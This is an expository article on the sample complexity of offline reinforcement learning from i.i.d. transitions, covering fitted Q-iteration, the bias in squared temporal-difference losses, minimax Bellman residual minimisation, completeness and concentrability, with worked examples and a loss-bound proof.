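# Sample complexity of batch reinforcement learning from i.i.d. data: Bellman error minimisation and concentrability

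## Learning a policy from a fixed set of transitions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program observes a system's state, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and finds the system in a new state. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time. In batch reinforcement learning, which recent papers mostly call "offline", the program must compute a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from a fixed set of recorded transitions, without trying out actions itself. The sample complexity is the number of transitions needed to find a good policy.

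The restriction to old data comes from practical constraints. *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration* (Antos, Szepesvári and Munos, 2007) is motivated by industrial control, where engineers collect data in field experiments, use it in the laboratory to design a better controller, and cannot collect new samples at will. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as examples. In these settings the environment includes people, whom nobody can simulate accurately, and experimental decisions can do harm. However, logs of normal operation often already exist.

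### Markov decision processes

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R with values between 0 and Rmax, a transition function P, a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, and a distribution ρ over start states. Taking action a in state s earns the reward R(s, a) and moves the system to a random next state s' with distribution P(s, a). "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, take S to be finite, though possibly very large, and rewards to be deterministic. The older papers allow continuous states and random rewards, which requires heavier notation.

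A policy π assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions:

π : S → Δ(A), where Δ(A) is the set of distributions over A.

Its expected return is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects, averaged over start states and over all the randomness that follows:

v^π = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with s₀ ∼ ρ and actions from π.

No policy can have a discounted return above Vmax = Rmax/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, Vmax is 100, and a reward 100 steps ahead is still weighted at about 37% of an immediate one. The effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter, is 1/(1−γ).

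Importance sampling estimates the return of a candidate policy directly from recorded trajectories. It weights each trajectory by the ratio of its probability under the candidate policy to its probability under the policy that produced the data. This can fail on long trajectories because the ratio is a product over time steps. Jiang and Xie give an example with a single state and two actions, where each recorded action is chosen by a coin flip. A deterministic candidate policy agrees with a recorded trajectory of 30 steps about once in a billion times, so nearly all the data receive weight zero, even though there are only two numbers to learn, the reward of each action. Methods that estimate value functions avoid this problem because they pool all the data that pass through the same state.

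### Value functions and the Bellman operator

The Q-function of a policy gives the expected return after a particular first action:

Q^π(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, later actions from π].

The optimal Q-function takes the best policy for each pair:

Q*(s, a) = max over π of Q^π(s, a).

For any function f on state-action pairs, the greedy policy picks the action with the highest score:

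π_f(s) = argmax over a of f(s, a).

The greedy policy of Q* is optimal from every start state, so knowing Q* is enough to find an optimal policy. Value-based methods look for a function close to Q* and output its greedy policy.

What makes Q* computable is a recursion. The Bellman operator T turns a function f into a new one, by taking the immediate reward and adding the discounted value that f assigns to the best action at the next state:

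(Tf)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max over a' of f(s', a')], with s' ∼ P(s, a).

Q* is the only function that T leaves unchanged. T is also a contraction in the maximum norm ‖·‖_∞, the largest absolute value over all pairs:

‖Tf − Tg‖_∞ ≤ γ‖f − g‖_∞.

So anyone who knows R and P can approximate Q* by value iteration, a classical dynamic programming method that starts from an arbitrary function and applies T repeatedly. Each application multiplies the distance to Q* by at most γ. A batch learner does not know P, so it cannot evaluate the expectation inside T. It sees only one random next state per recorded transition.

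### The data

The dataset D contains n tuples (s, a, r, s'). Each pair (s, a) is an independent draw from a data distribution μ over state-action pairs, r is the reward R(s, a), and s' is a draw from P(s, a). The learner may or may not know μ. Chen and Jiang remark that most algorithms do not use it.

Assuming that transitions are independent and identically distributed greatly simplifies the analysis. Logs usually consist of trajectories, in which each transition starts in the state where the previous one ended. Ten thousand consecutive readings from a slowly changing machine can carry far less information than ten thousand taken at random times. The i.i.d. assumption rules out this dependence, along with any drift in how the data were generated, so the standard inequalities for averages of independent variables apply. However, μ may still differ from the distribution of states that the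 learned policy later visits, and much of the theory's difficulty comes from this mismatch.

The literature has two other data models. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, assume a simulator that the learner can query at will. Their algorithm draws base states independently from a distribution over states and samples several rewards and next states for every action at each of them. This lets it average over the randomness of a single transition, whereas a recorded dataset from a large state space will seldom contain the same state-action pair twice. Antos and colleagues assume one long trajectory produced by a fixed policy. They require exponential β-mixing instead of independence, which roughly means that the dependence between two stretches of the trajectory decays exponentially with the time between them. With slower (algebraic) mixing, their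 error bound would shrink only with the logarithm of the number of samples.

*Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (Lin, Miao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a hybrid setting, in which the data come from many independent subjects but are dependent within each subject's trajectory.

### Function classes and fitted Q-iteration

If there are few states, a learner can keep a table with one entry per state-action pair. But a state made of 100 yes-or-no attributes has about 10³⁰ possible values, so any dataset will cover only a tiny fraction of the table. The learner therefore has to generalise, usually by using a function class F, which is a set of candidate functions from state-action pairs to the interval [0, Vmax]. For example, F could be all the functions that a neural network of a given shape can represent.

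Chen and Jiang take F to be finite but possibly exponentially large, and its size enters their bounds only as ln|F|. The logarithm comes from a standard use of Hoeffding's inequality. For one fixed function with values in [0, 1], the average over n independent samples lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true mean with probability at least 1−δ. If each function is instead allowed a failure probability of δ/|F|, the guarantee holds for all functions in F simultaneously with probability at least 1−δ, and ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2|F|/δ). A model with 1,000 parameters of 32 bits each can represent at most 2^32,000 functions, and the logarithm of that number is only about 22,000. For infinite classes, other measures of capacity, such as covering numbers, replace ln|F|.

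The most natural demand on F is realizability:

Q* ∈ F.

The guarantees for the algorithm below require the class F to be complete, meaning that Tf is in F for every f in F. This is a stronger requirement than in ordinary supervised learning, where it is enough for the class to contain the target.

The algorithm is fitted Q-iteration (FQI), which got its name from Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*. It imitates value iteration by least squares:

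1. Choose any starting function f₀ in F.
2. In round k, compute for every tuple (s, a, r, s') in D the target y = r + γ max over a' of fₖ₋₁(s', a').
3. Let fₖ be the function f in F with the smallest average of (f(s, a) − y)² over D.
4. After K rounds, output the greedy policy of the last function.

For a given pair (s, a), the target y is random because s' is, and its expectation is (Tfₖ₋₁)(s, a). Least-squares regression estimates conditional expectations, so each round approximately applies T once without building a model of P. If f₀ is zero, round 1 fits the immediate rewards, round 2 fits the best return over two steps, and so on. Each round reuses the same tuples and recomputes only the targets.

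Ernst and colleagues ran the method with ensembles of regression trees, but step 3 can use any regression procedure. Chen and Jiang note that DQN, the deep-learning algorithm known for playing video games, amounts to a stochastic version of FQI when it runs on recorded data and updates its target network slowly.

The FQI iterates f₁, f₂, … can oscillate forever, so the guarantees concern the policy after K rounds and do not assume convergence. The number of rounds rarely limits performance. Ernst and colleagues quote a classical bound: if every application of T is exact, the greedy policy after K rounds loses at most 2γ^K·Rmax/(1−γ)². For γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1, this falls below 0.1, one per cent of Vmax, at K = 73. More rounds require only more computation, but they do not remove errors from the finite dataset.

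### What a sample complexity bound guarantees

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define sample complexity as the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold. For batch learning of a policy, write v* for the expected return of an optimal policy and π̂ for the policy that the algorithm outputs. The guarantee then has the form

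v* − v^π̂ ≤ ε·Vmax with probability at least 1−δ,

as soon as n exceeds some explicit expression in ε, δ and the properties of the problem. The probability refers to the draw of the dataset: with a chance of at most δ the sample is so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails. Scaling by Vmax makes ε a fraction, and ε = 1 would be no guarantee at all, since every return lies between 0 and Vmax. With γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, ε = 0.05 permits a loss of 5 out of a possible 100. The loss is also an average over start states from ρ, so the policy may do badly from a start state that ρ makes rare.

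An asymptotic guarantee that the loss goes to zero as n grows is much weaker than a finite-sample bound. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with importance sampling, which has such a guarantee when the data fully cover the actions. The asymptotic guarantee absorbs a factor exponential in the horizon into its constants, and only a finite-sample bound makes that factor explicit.

For the same reason the expression for n should not contain the number of states. With a table, it has to. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a lower bound for independent samples, by which no algorithm can guarantee a loss below ε (here the loss itself, not a fraction of Vmax) on every MDP unless n is at least of order

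|S|·C*/((1−γ)³ε²),

where C* measures how poorly the data cover the pairs that an optimal policy visits. For the state with 100 yes-or-no attributes, that is hopeless. A bound in terms of ln|F| gets around the obstacle because F brings in prior knowledge about what Q* looks like, which a table lacks. It has a further convenience. A finite-sample bound without |S| carries over to continuous state spaces with little more than a change of notation, as Jiang and Xie observe, and this is why many recent papers can assume finite S without losing much.

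### Three steps from data to a guarantee

The proofs differ in their details, but they all go through regression, a change of distribution, and accumulation over the horizon.

Regression makes an error small under μ. In FQI the relevant error is the difference between fₖ and its target function Tfₖ₋₁, and the yardstick is the μ-weighted norm,

‖g‖_μ = √(E[g(s, a)²]), with (s, a) ∼ μ.

This is an average, so it can be far smaller than the maximum norm, in which T contracts. Suppose fₖ is off by 10 on a set of pairs that has probability 1/10,000 under μ, and exact elsewhere. The maximum norm of the error is then 10, but the μ-weighted norm is only 0.1. Least squares on draws from μ can control the weighted norm but not the maximum norm.

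The analysis then converts the error under μ into error under the distributions of the states that policies visit. If some policy spends half its time on those badly fitted pairs, the weighted norm of the error is about 7 under that policy's distribution, seventy times its value under μ. Greedy policies are prone to this because they pick the actions with the highest estimates, which include overestimated ones. To exclude such cases, the theorems assume a limit, the concentrability coefficient C, on how much more probable any pair can be under a policy than under μ.

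Finally, the error accumulates over the horizon. The distance from fₖ to Q* is at most the new regression error plus γ times the previous round's distance, with the change of distribution affecting both terms. Summing over rounds gives a factor of up to 1/(1−γ). Acting greedily on an inaccurate function can then lose reward at every time step, which multiplies the bound by another factor of up to 1/(1−γ). In Chen and Jiang's analysis of FQI, the product is 2/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.99 this is 20,000, so with rewards of at most 1, a regression error of 0.01 per round gives a bound of 200 on a loss that cannot exceed 100, even before including the factor for the change of distribution.

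## The Bellman error and how to estimate it from data

FQI approaches Q* through a sequence of regressions. An older idea is to look directly for a function that satisfies f = Tf, or comes as close to it as F allows. Antos and colleagues trace this idea to Schweitzer and Seidmann (1985), who assumed full knowledge of a finite MDP. The difference f − Tf is the Bellman error, or Bellman residual. It has a value at every state-action pair, and the μ-weighted norm turns these values into one number, the squared Bellman error:

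‖f − Tf‖²_μ = E[(f(s, a) − (Tf)(s, a))²], with (s, a) ∼ μ.

The squared Bellman error of Q* is zero. If μ gives every pair positive probability, no other function has zero error, so minimising the squared Bellman error over a realizable class would find Q*. Because the error is weighted by μ, an average over the dataset can estimate the outer expectation. The term (Tf)(s, a) inside the square is harder to estimate because it is itself an expectation over next states, and each data point contains only one sampled next state.

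### Why squared temporal differences are biased

Write V_f(s') for the maximum of f(s', a') over actions a', which is the value that f assigns to the next state. The obvious stand-in for (Tf)(s, a) is the sampled target

y_f = r + γV_f(s').

The difference y_f − f(s, a) is called the temporal difference. For a given pair (s, a), its expectation is (Tf)(s, a) − f(s, a), so a single sample gives an unbiased estimate of the Bellman error, up to sign. The naive method squares the temporal differences, averages them over the dataset and picks the f with the lowest average.

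Squaring introduces a bias. To see this, split the temporal difference into two parts:

y_f − f(s, a) = [(Tf)(s, a) − f(s, a)] + γ[V_f(s') − E V_f(s')].

Once (s, a) is given, the part in the first bracket is a constant and the part in the second is random with mean zero. Their product therefore averages to zero, and only the squares remain:

E[(f(s, a) − y_f)² | s, a] = (f(s, a) − (Tf)(s, a))² + γ² Var[V_f(s') | s, a].

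Averaged over μ, the naive loss exceeds the squared Bellman error by γ² times the conditional variance of the next state's value. More data do not remove this bias, because the empirical average converges to the sum of the squared Bellman error and the variance term. The bias disappears if transitions are deterministic. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (Kang and Jang, 2025) and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) give the same formula for entropy-regularised problems, where a smooth function replaces the maximum over actions.

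Ordinary regression has a similar decomposition. The expected squared error of a predictor is its squared distance from the conditional mean plus the variance of the label. Jiang and Xie explain that this variance is harmless because it is the same for every predictor, so it does not affect which one has the lowest error. In the naive Bellman loss, the label y_f depends on f, so the variance changes from candidate to candidate. Antos and colleagues compare the extra term to a smoothness penalty, since it vanishes when f is constant. Statisticians often add such penalties on purpose, but they choose the strength and can reduce it as the data grow, whereas here γ and the transition probabilities fix it.

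A small example shows the size of the effect. There are three states with one action each, so a function V of the state is enough. Let γ = 0.9 and let μ be uniform. State x leads to y or z with equal chance and no reward. State y then pays 1 and the process ends, while z pays 0 and the process ends. The true values are V(y) = 1, V(z) = 0 and V(x) = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Take the candidates

V(x) = 0.45, V(y) = 1 − a, V(z) = a, with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1.

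The Bellman error at x is zero for every a, because the average of V(y) and V(z) is always 0.5. At y and z it is −a and a, so the squared Bellman error is 2a²/3, with its minimum at the true values, a = 0. The naive loss also includes the variance at x. The next state's value lies 0.5 − a above or below its mean, which contributes 0.81(0.5 − a)² = 0.2025(1 − 2a)². The naive loss is therefore

(2a² + 0.2025(1 − 2a)²)/3.

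Setting the derivative to zero gives a = 0.2025/1.405 ≈ 0.144.

| Candidate | Squared Bellman error | Variance term | Naive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 (true values) | 0 | 0.0675 | 0.0675 |
| a ≈ 0.144 | 0.0138 | 0.0342 | 0.0480 |

Even with unlimited data and a class that contains the true values, the naive method returns V(y) ≈ 0.856 and V(z) ≈ 0.144. Such errors can change decisions, since an agent using these estimates would choose another state worth 0.9 over y.

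### Drawing two next states

Jiang and Xie credit Baird (1995) with identifying the problem and proposing to draw two next states, s' and s'', independently from P(s, a). The squared temporal difference then gives way to a product:

(f(s, a) − r − γV_f(s')) · (f(s, a) − r − γV_f(s'')).

Given the pair (s, a), the factors are independent and each has expectation f(s, a) − (Tf)(s, a), so their expected product is the squared Bellman error. In the example, the two temporal differences at x have the same size, 0.9(0.5 − a), and independent signs. Their product is positive as often as negative and averages to zero, which leaves the correct loss 2a²/3.

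The method needs a simulator. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Bellman Residual Minimization* (Maillard, Munos and colleagues, 2010) assumes one that returns a reward and an independent next state for any state-action pair on request. Such access has a second advantage because, as Chen and Jiang note, algorithms with several samples from the same state can succeed with realizability as the only condition on the function class.

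Data from a large state space seldom contain the same state-action pair twice. Antos and colleagues therefore consider treating transitions from neighbouring states as if they came from the same state, but this requires defining which states are close.

### Cancelling the variance with an auxiliary function

Antos and colleagues instead introduce an auxiliary function h, whose errors have the same unwanted variance, and subtract. Their modified loss is

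M(f, h) = ‖f − Tf‖²_μ − ‖h − Tf‖²_μ.

To write the version that uses data, let L_D(g; f) be the average of (g(s, a) − y_f)² over the dataset. Here g is the function under test and f supplies the target. The naive loss is L_D(f; f), and the empirical modified loss is

M_D(f, h) = L_D(f; f) − L_D(h; f).

Lemma 1 of Antos and colleagues states that M_D is unbiased: for any fixed f and h, E[M_D(f, h)] = M(f, h). The proof applies the variance decomposition twice. For a given pair,

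E[(f(s, a) − y_f)² | s, a] = (f(s, a) − (Tf)(s, a))² + Var[y_f | s, a],

E[(h(s, a) − y_f)² | s, a] = (h(s, a) − (Tf)(s, a))² + Var[y_f | s, a].

Both lines use the same target, so they contain the same variance. Subtracting one from the other cancels it, and averaging over (s, a) ∼ μ gives M(f, h).

Expanding the squares shows the same cancellation:

(f − y_f)² − (h − y_f)² = (f − h)(f + h − 2y_f).

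No square of y_f survives. The expression is linear in the random target, so one next state is enough to estimate its expectation.

The original lemma concerns the Bellman operator of a fixed policy and data from a single trajectory. It weights each sample by the inverse probability of the recorded action so that all actions count equally. This requires the data-collecting policy to take every action with positive probability. The weights are unnecessary with i.i.d. draws and a norm weighted by μ. The argument is the same for T.

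An arbitrary h would not do, since M(f, h) equals the squared Bellman error only if h = Tf. The learner does not know Tf, but it can search for h in an auxiliary class G:

choose f in F to minimise the maximum over h in G of M_D(f, h).

This is minimax, or modified, Bellman residual minimisation. L_D(h; f) enters M_D with a minus sign, so maximising M_D over h minimises L_D(h; f), which is an ordinary least-squares fit of h to the targets y_f. The fitted h approximates Tf, and its remaining squared error approximates the variance.

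In the three-state example, Tf is 0.45 at x, 1 at y and 0 at z for every a. With h = Tf, L_D(h; f) converges to the variance term in the table. The modified loss is 0.0480 − 0.0342 = 0.0138 at a ≈ 0.144 and 0.0675 − 0.0675 = 0 at a = 0, so the minimum is back at the true values.

Lemma 1 covers a fixed h, but the method selects h using the same data, which can lead to overfitting. Suppose G contained every function with values in [0, Vmax] and no pair occurred twice in the dataset. Then h could match every target exactly, L_D(h; f) would be zero, and the method would reduce to the naive loss it was meant to correct. Chen and Jiang therefore require that G both contain the right functions and have limited statistical complexity.

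Kang and Jang derive the correction from the identity

c² = max over numbers h of (2hc − h²),

where c is the expected temporal difference at a pair. The right-hand side is linear in c, so again one sample suffices. Jiang and Xie describe a variant in which the auxiliary function represents the Bellman error f − Tf instead of Tf. The requirement on the auxiliary class changes accordingly, but the analysis is similar.

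Solving a minimax problem can be harder than solving a regression. For linear classes, the minimax problem has a closed-form solution, which is the same as that of an older method, least-squares temporal differences. For neural networks, Jiang and Xie consider it less clear whether the problem is tractable. Kang and Jang analyse stochastic gradient steps that descend in f and ascend in the auxiliary function. In the entropy-regularised setting, they show that the excess loss after m steps with n independent samples is at most of order 1/n + 1/m. Their proof assumes, among other things, that the gradient of the loss is large wherever the loss is far from its optimum.

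### Completeness and the inherent Bellman error

With unlimited data, the minimax method minimises

‖f − Tf‖²_μ − min over h in G of ‖h − Tf‖²_μ.

If G contains Tf, the subtracted term is zero and the objective is the squared Bellman error. Otherwise the objective is below the squared Bellman error by the squared distance from Tf to G. This shortfall generally depends on f, so it can change the ranking of candidates. If it is at most ε for every f in F, the selected function's squared Bellman error is at most ε above the smallest in F. Kang and Jang give a guarantee of this form.

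A two-state example shows how badly a missing Tf can mislead the method. State u leads to v, v leads back to itself, and neither transition pays a reward. Let μ be uniform, γ = 5/6, and let F consist of the functions

V(u) = θ, V(v) = 2θ, with 0 ≤ θ ≤ 1.

The true values are zero, so F is realizable with θ = 0. For any θ, Tf equals 2γθ = 5θ/3 at both states. The Bellman error is θ − 5θ/3 = −2θ/3 at u and 2θ − 5θ/3 = θ/3 at v, so the squared Bellman error is 5θ²/18.

 

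When G = F, the function in F closest to Tf has parameter (5θ/3 + 2 × 5θ/3)/5 = θ, so it is f itself. The subtracted term then equals the whole squared Bellman error, and the objective is zero for every θ. Even with unlimited data, the minimax method cannot be used to tell the true values from any other candidate. Minimising the naive loss would give θ = 0 here, because the transitions are deterministic.

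The condition that rules this out is completeness:

Tf ∈ G for every f in F.

If G = F, completeness requires that F be closed under T. For a finite F, closure implies realizability. Starting from any f in F, the functions Tf, T²f, … all stay in F, and each application of T multiplies the distance to Q* by at most γ. If none of them were Q*, they would all be different, which is impossible in a finite set.

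Enlarging F preserves realizability but can break completeness. In the three-state example, the class that contains only Q* is complete because TQ* = Q*. If we add the function g with values 0.45, 1 and 0.5 at x, y and z, the class is no longer complete, because Tg has values 0.675, 1 and 0 and lies outside it. Adding Tg as well restores completeness. In supervised learning, a model that underfits can be replaced with a richer one. Jiang and Xie point out that a richer class may violate completeness more than its subset does, which complicates the choice of a model. With a separate auxiliary class G, enlarging G can only help to satisfy the condition, though it adds functions to fit, while enlarging F can make the condition harder to satisfy.

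Completeness holds in some structured problems, such as linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state-action pair. Tf is then linear in those features for every f, so the class of linear functions is complete. Chen and Jiang show that the class of functions that are constant on groups of states is complete if and only if the grouping is a bisimulation. This means that, for each action, states in the same group have the same reward and the same probability of moving into each group.

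When completeness holds only approximately, the inherent Bellman error measures the violation. For G = F it is

sup over f in F of inf over g in F of ‖g − Tf‖_μ,

the worst distance from Tf to the class. Munos and Szepesvári introduced the concept under the name "inherent Bellman residual", as a measure of how well the function space fits the dynamics and rewards. In the two-state example it is √(5/18) ≈ 0.53, which the class attains at θ = 1.

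Papers define the inherent Bellman error differently. Chen and Jiang use the squared norm, as does Jamieson in lecture slides for a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning. Their definition gives 5/18 ≈ 0.28 for the two-state example. Antos and colleagues do not square the norm, so a √ε term in one bound may correspond to an ε term in another. They call their version, which uses the operators of greedy policies, the "inherent one-step Bellman-error", and reserve "inherent Bellman-error" for the smallest Bellman error that the class can achieve for the worst greedy policy.

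### Fixed targets in fitted Q-iteration

FQI avoids the variance bias without an auxiliary function. Its loss in round k is L_D(f; fₖ₋₁), with expected value

‖f − Tfₖ₋₁‖²_μ + γ² E[Var(V_{fₖ₋₁}(s') | s, a)].

The variance term does not contain f, so it is ordinary label noise and has no effect on the minimiser. If the three-state example starts from a candidate with parameter a₀, the expected loss in the first round is

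(2a² + 0.2025(1 − 2a₀)²)/3.

Its minimum is at a = 0 for every a₀, and one round with unlimited data finds the true values.

However, each round of FQI minimises the distance from fₖ to Tfₖ₋₁, which is not the Bellman error of fₖ. The two agree only when fₖ = fₖ₋₁. FQI also needs completeness, since each regression can approximate Tfₖ₋₁ only if the class contains a function close to it.

Chen and Jiang's Proposition 1 formalises the connection to the minimax method. Let G = F, and let f̂ be the minimax solution on a given dataset.

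- If the minimax objective at f̂ is zero, f̂ is a fixed point of FQI.
- If FQI reaches a round with fₖ = fₖ₋₁, then fₖ solves the minimax problem, and it is also the maximising h.
- If the minimax objective at f̂ is positive, FQI has no fixed point and oscillates.

The proof uses the fact that, for a given f, the h that maximises M_D(f, h) is the least-squares fit to the targets y_f, which is what FQI would compute in its next round. The minimax objective therefore measures how much one more round of FQI would reduce the regression loss on the current targets. It is never negative, because h = f is always allowed, and it is zero when f fits its own targets as well as any function in F. If it is positive for every f in F, FQI changes its estimate every round, while the minimax method still returns the function with the smallest reduction.

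The methods can agree on a wrong answer. In the two-state example, every θ is a fixed point of FQI, so FQI stays wherever it starts, and every θ also solves the minimax problem. If γ were above 5/6 and θ had no upper limit, each round would multiply θ by 1.2γ > 1 and FQI would diverge.

### When the learner sees only features

In the 2018 edition of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Sutton and Barto raise a more basic objection, that the Bellman error may be impossible to learn from any amount of data. In their argument, as Chen and Jiang describe it, the learner cannot identify states and observes only the values that the candidate functions take there. Many algorithms, including FQI, use states only through these values. Sutton and Barto construct two processes that produce identical data for such a learner, although the same value function has a different Bellman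 error in each.

A change to the three-state example has the same effect. Replace x by two states, x₁ and x₂, which occur equally often. State x₁ always leads to y and x₂ always leads to z. Every candidate gives both the value 0.45, so the learner cannot tell them apart, and its data look exactly as before: an apparent x, followed by y or z with equal chance. But the transitions are now deterministic, and the Bellman errors at x₁ and x₂ are −0.45(1 − 2a) and 0.45(1 − 2a). The squared Bellman error has become

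(2a² + 0.2025(1 − 2a)²)/3,

which was the naive loss in the original process. Its minimum is at a ≈ 0.144, compared with a = 0 before. No method can find both minima from the same data. In the modified process, minimising the true Bellman error even gives the wrong values for y and z.

Chen and Jiang observe that Sutton and Barto's construction lacks realizability. The modified example also lacks it, because the true values of x₁ and x₂ are 0.9 and 0, but every candidate assigns the two states the same value. The argument therefore does not show that learning a good policy is impossible when F contains Q*.

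Chen and Jiang prove that a near-optimal policy can be learned in small state spaces if the function class is realizable, meaning that it contains Q*, and every state-action pair has a reasonable share of the samples. Their result holds even for an algorithm that uses only the values the candidate functions assign to states. The number of samples needed is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, the horizon and the required accuracy. The algorithm merges states if every candidate gives them the same values. Since Q* is one of the candidates, merged states have the same optimal values, so merging does no harm. A proof that realizability alone is too weak must therefore use state spaces so large that a polynomial dependence on their size is unacceptable.

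## From a small Bellman error to a good policy

The minimax method and FQI each make an error small under μ, but this alone does not guarantee a high return. The loss v* − v^π_f of the greedy policy π_f depends on which states the policy visits and on how the errors in f affect its choices there.

### The maximum-norm bound

The older analysis of approximate value iteration measures every error in the maximum norm. It uses functions V of the state alone, with a policy that looks one step ahead and picks the action with the highest R(s, a) + γE[V(s')]. Suppose that in every round the computed function Vₖ differs from the exact Bellman update of Vₖ₋₁ by at most ε at every state. The update contracts distances by γ, so the distance to the optimal value function V* satisfies

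‖Vₖ − V*‖_∞ ≤ ε + γ‖Vₖ₋₁ − V*‖_∞.

After many rounds the distance is at most about ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ). An error of size e in V can make the policy overrate one action by γe and underrate another by γe, which costs up to 2γe in a single decision. The policy may repeat the mistake at every time step, and this contributes another factor of 1/(1−γ). The result is

loss ≤ 2γε/(1−γ)²,

or 180ε for γ = 0.9. With Q-functions the policy compares the scores f(s, a) directly, without a discounted step in between, and 2γ becomes 2.

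This bound has no coefficient for the mismatch between data and policy. Munos and Szepesvári explain that each step back in time averages the errors over next states, and an average of numbers no larger than ε is no larger than ε, whatever the distribution. The bound therefore holds whichever states the policy visits, but it requires the error to be at most ε at every state.

Regression cannot guarantee that. Suppose a set of pairs has probability 1/100,000 under μ. A dataset of 10,000 independent draws misses the whole set with probability (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.90. When it does, the data constrain the fit on these pairs only through the structure of the class F, and the fit can be wrong there by as much as Vmax without affecting the training loss.

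In a finite space there is a crude conversion,

‖g‖_∞ ≤ ‖g‖_μ/√μ_min,

where μ_min is the smallest probability that μ gives to any pair. But μ_min is at most one over the number of pairs, so the factor 1/√μ_min is at least the square root of that number. For the state with 100 yes-or-no attributes this is about 10¹⁵. The conversion brings back the dependence on the size of the state space.

### Admissible distributions and the coefficient C

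An error at a pair that no policy reaches does no harm. Chen and Jiang therefore restrict attention to admissible distributions, the state-action distributions that some policy produces at some time step. Formally, ν is admissible if there are a policy π and a time t ≥ 0 with

ν(s, a) = Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), where s₀ ∼ ρ and the actions come from π.

The policy may randomise, and it may follow a different rule at each time step. The concentrability coefficient C is the smallest number for which

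ν(s, a) ≤ C·μ(s, a) for every admissible ν and every pair (s, a).

C is at least 1, because ν and μ both sum to one. It is infinite if μ gives probability zero to a pair that some policy can reach. Chen and Jiang credit the original definition to Munos (2003). Other versions average the ratio over time steps or limit a single transition, and their bounds have the same general form.

The coefficient enters the proofs through a short lemma. For any function g and any admissible ν,

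‖g‖_ν ≤ √C·‖g‖_μ.

To prove it, write the squared norm as a sum and replace ν by its upper limit:

‖g‖²_ν = Σ ν(s, a)g(s, a)² ≤ Σ C·μ(s, a)g(s, a)² = C‖g‖²_μ.

Taking square roots gives the claim. The inequality becomes an equality when g is non-zero only on pairs where ν is exactly C times μ. The badly fitted pairs in the first section's example came close to this worst case. The ratio there was 5,000, and the norm grew by its square root, a factor of about 71.

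The same proof works for norms built from p-th powers instead of squares, with C^(1/p) in place of √C. This factor is C for average absolute errors (p = 1) and approaches 1 as p grows, which agrees with the maximum-norm analysis, which has no concentrability coefficient.

### The loss of a greedy policy

Chen and Jiang's proof first bounds the loss by the distance from f to Q*, then bounds that distance by the Bellman error. Each step introduces a factor of 1/(1−γ).

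The first half starts from an identity that Chen and Jiang take from Kakade and Langford (2002). Let sₜ be the state that the greedy policy π_f reaches at time t. Then

v* − v^π_f = Σ γᵗ E[V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, π_f(sₜ))], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Each term is the value lost by taking the greedy policy's action once and acting optimally afterwards. Let π* be an optimal policy, so that V*(s) = Q*(s, π*(s)). The greedy policy picks the action with the highest score, hence f(s, π_f(s)) − f(s, π*(s)) is never negative, and adding it to the term gives an upper bound:

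V*(s) − Q*(s, π_f(s)) ≤ [Q*(s, π*(s)) − f(s, π*(s))] + [f(s, π_f(s)) − Q*(s, π_f(s))].

Each bracket is now an error of f at a single pair. The pair (sₜ, π_f(sₜ)) has an admissible distribution. So does (sₜ, π*(sₜ)), which comes from a policy that follows π_f until time t and then switches to π*. This is one reason why the definition allows the rule to change over time. Let B be the largest value (strictly, the supremum) of ‖f − Q*‖_ν over all admissible ν. A mean absolute error is never larger than the corresponding root mean square, so each bracket contributes at most B at every time step, and

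v* − v^π_f ≤ 2B/(1−γ).

For the second half, take any admissible ν. Since Q* = TQ*, the triangle inequality gives

‖f − Q*‖_ν ≤ ‖f − Tf‖_ν + ‖Tf − TQ*‖_ν.

By the lemma, the first term on the right is at most √C‖f − Tf‖_μ. In the second term the rewards cancel, leaving γ times the expected difference between V_f(s') and V*(s'), where s' is the next state and V_f(s') = max_a f(s', a). The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so this term is at most γ times the root mean square of V_f(s') − V*(s').

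The difference between two maxima is no larger than the difference between the two functions at one well-chosen action, namely the action a' that attains the larger maximum. If f has the larger maximum, for example, then V*(s') is at least Q*(s', a'), and the gap is at most f(s', a') − Q*(s', a'). Let ν' be the distribution of (s', a'). Then

‖f − Q*‖_ν ≤ √C‖f − Tf‖_μ + γ‖f − Q*‖_ν'.

The distribution ν' is itself admissible. Whatever policy produces ν at time t can continue for one more step and choose a' there. The last norm is therefore at most B. As the inequality holds for every admissible ν, it also holds for the supremum:

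B ≤ √C‖f − Tf‖_μ + γB.

B is finite because f and Q* both lie between 0 and Vmax, so it is legitimate to subtract γB from both sides. This gives B ≤ √C‖f − Tf‖_μ/(1−γ), and together with the first half

v* − v^π_f ≤ 2√C/(1−γ)² · ‖f − Tf‖_μ.

As Chen and Jiang note, Singh and Yee (1994) had already proved the link between the Bellman error and the distance to Q* in the maximum norm.

The recursion works only because ν', the distribution one step after ν, is admissible whenever ν is. Chen and Jiang state their Lemma 15 for any distribution ν, but C limits only the admissible ones, so the proof holds only for admissible ν. If C covered only the distributions of the first ten time steps and ν were the tenth, ν' would lie outside the set and nothing would limit the error under it.

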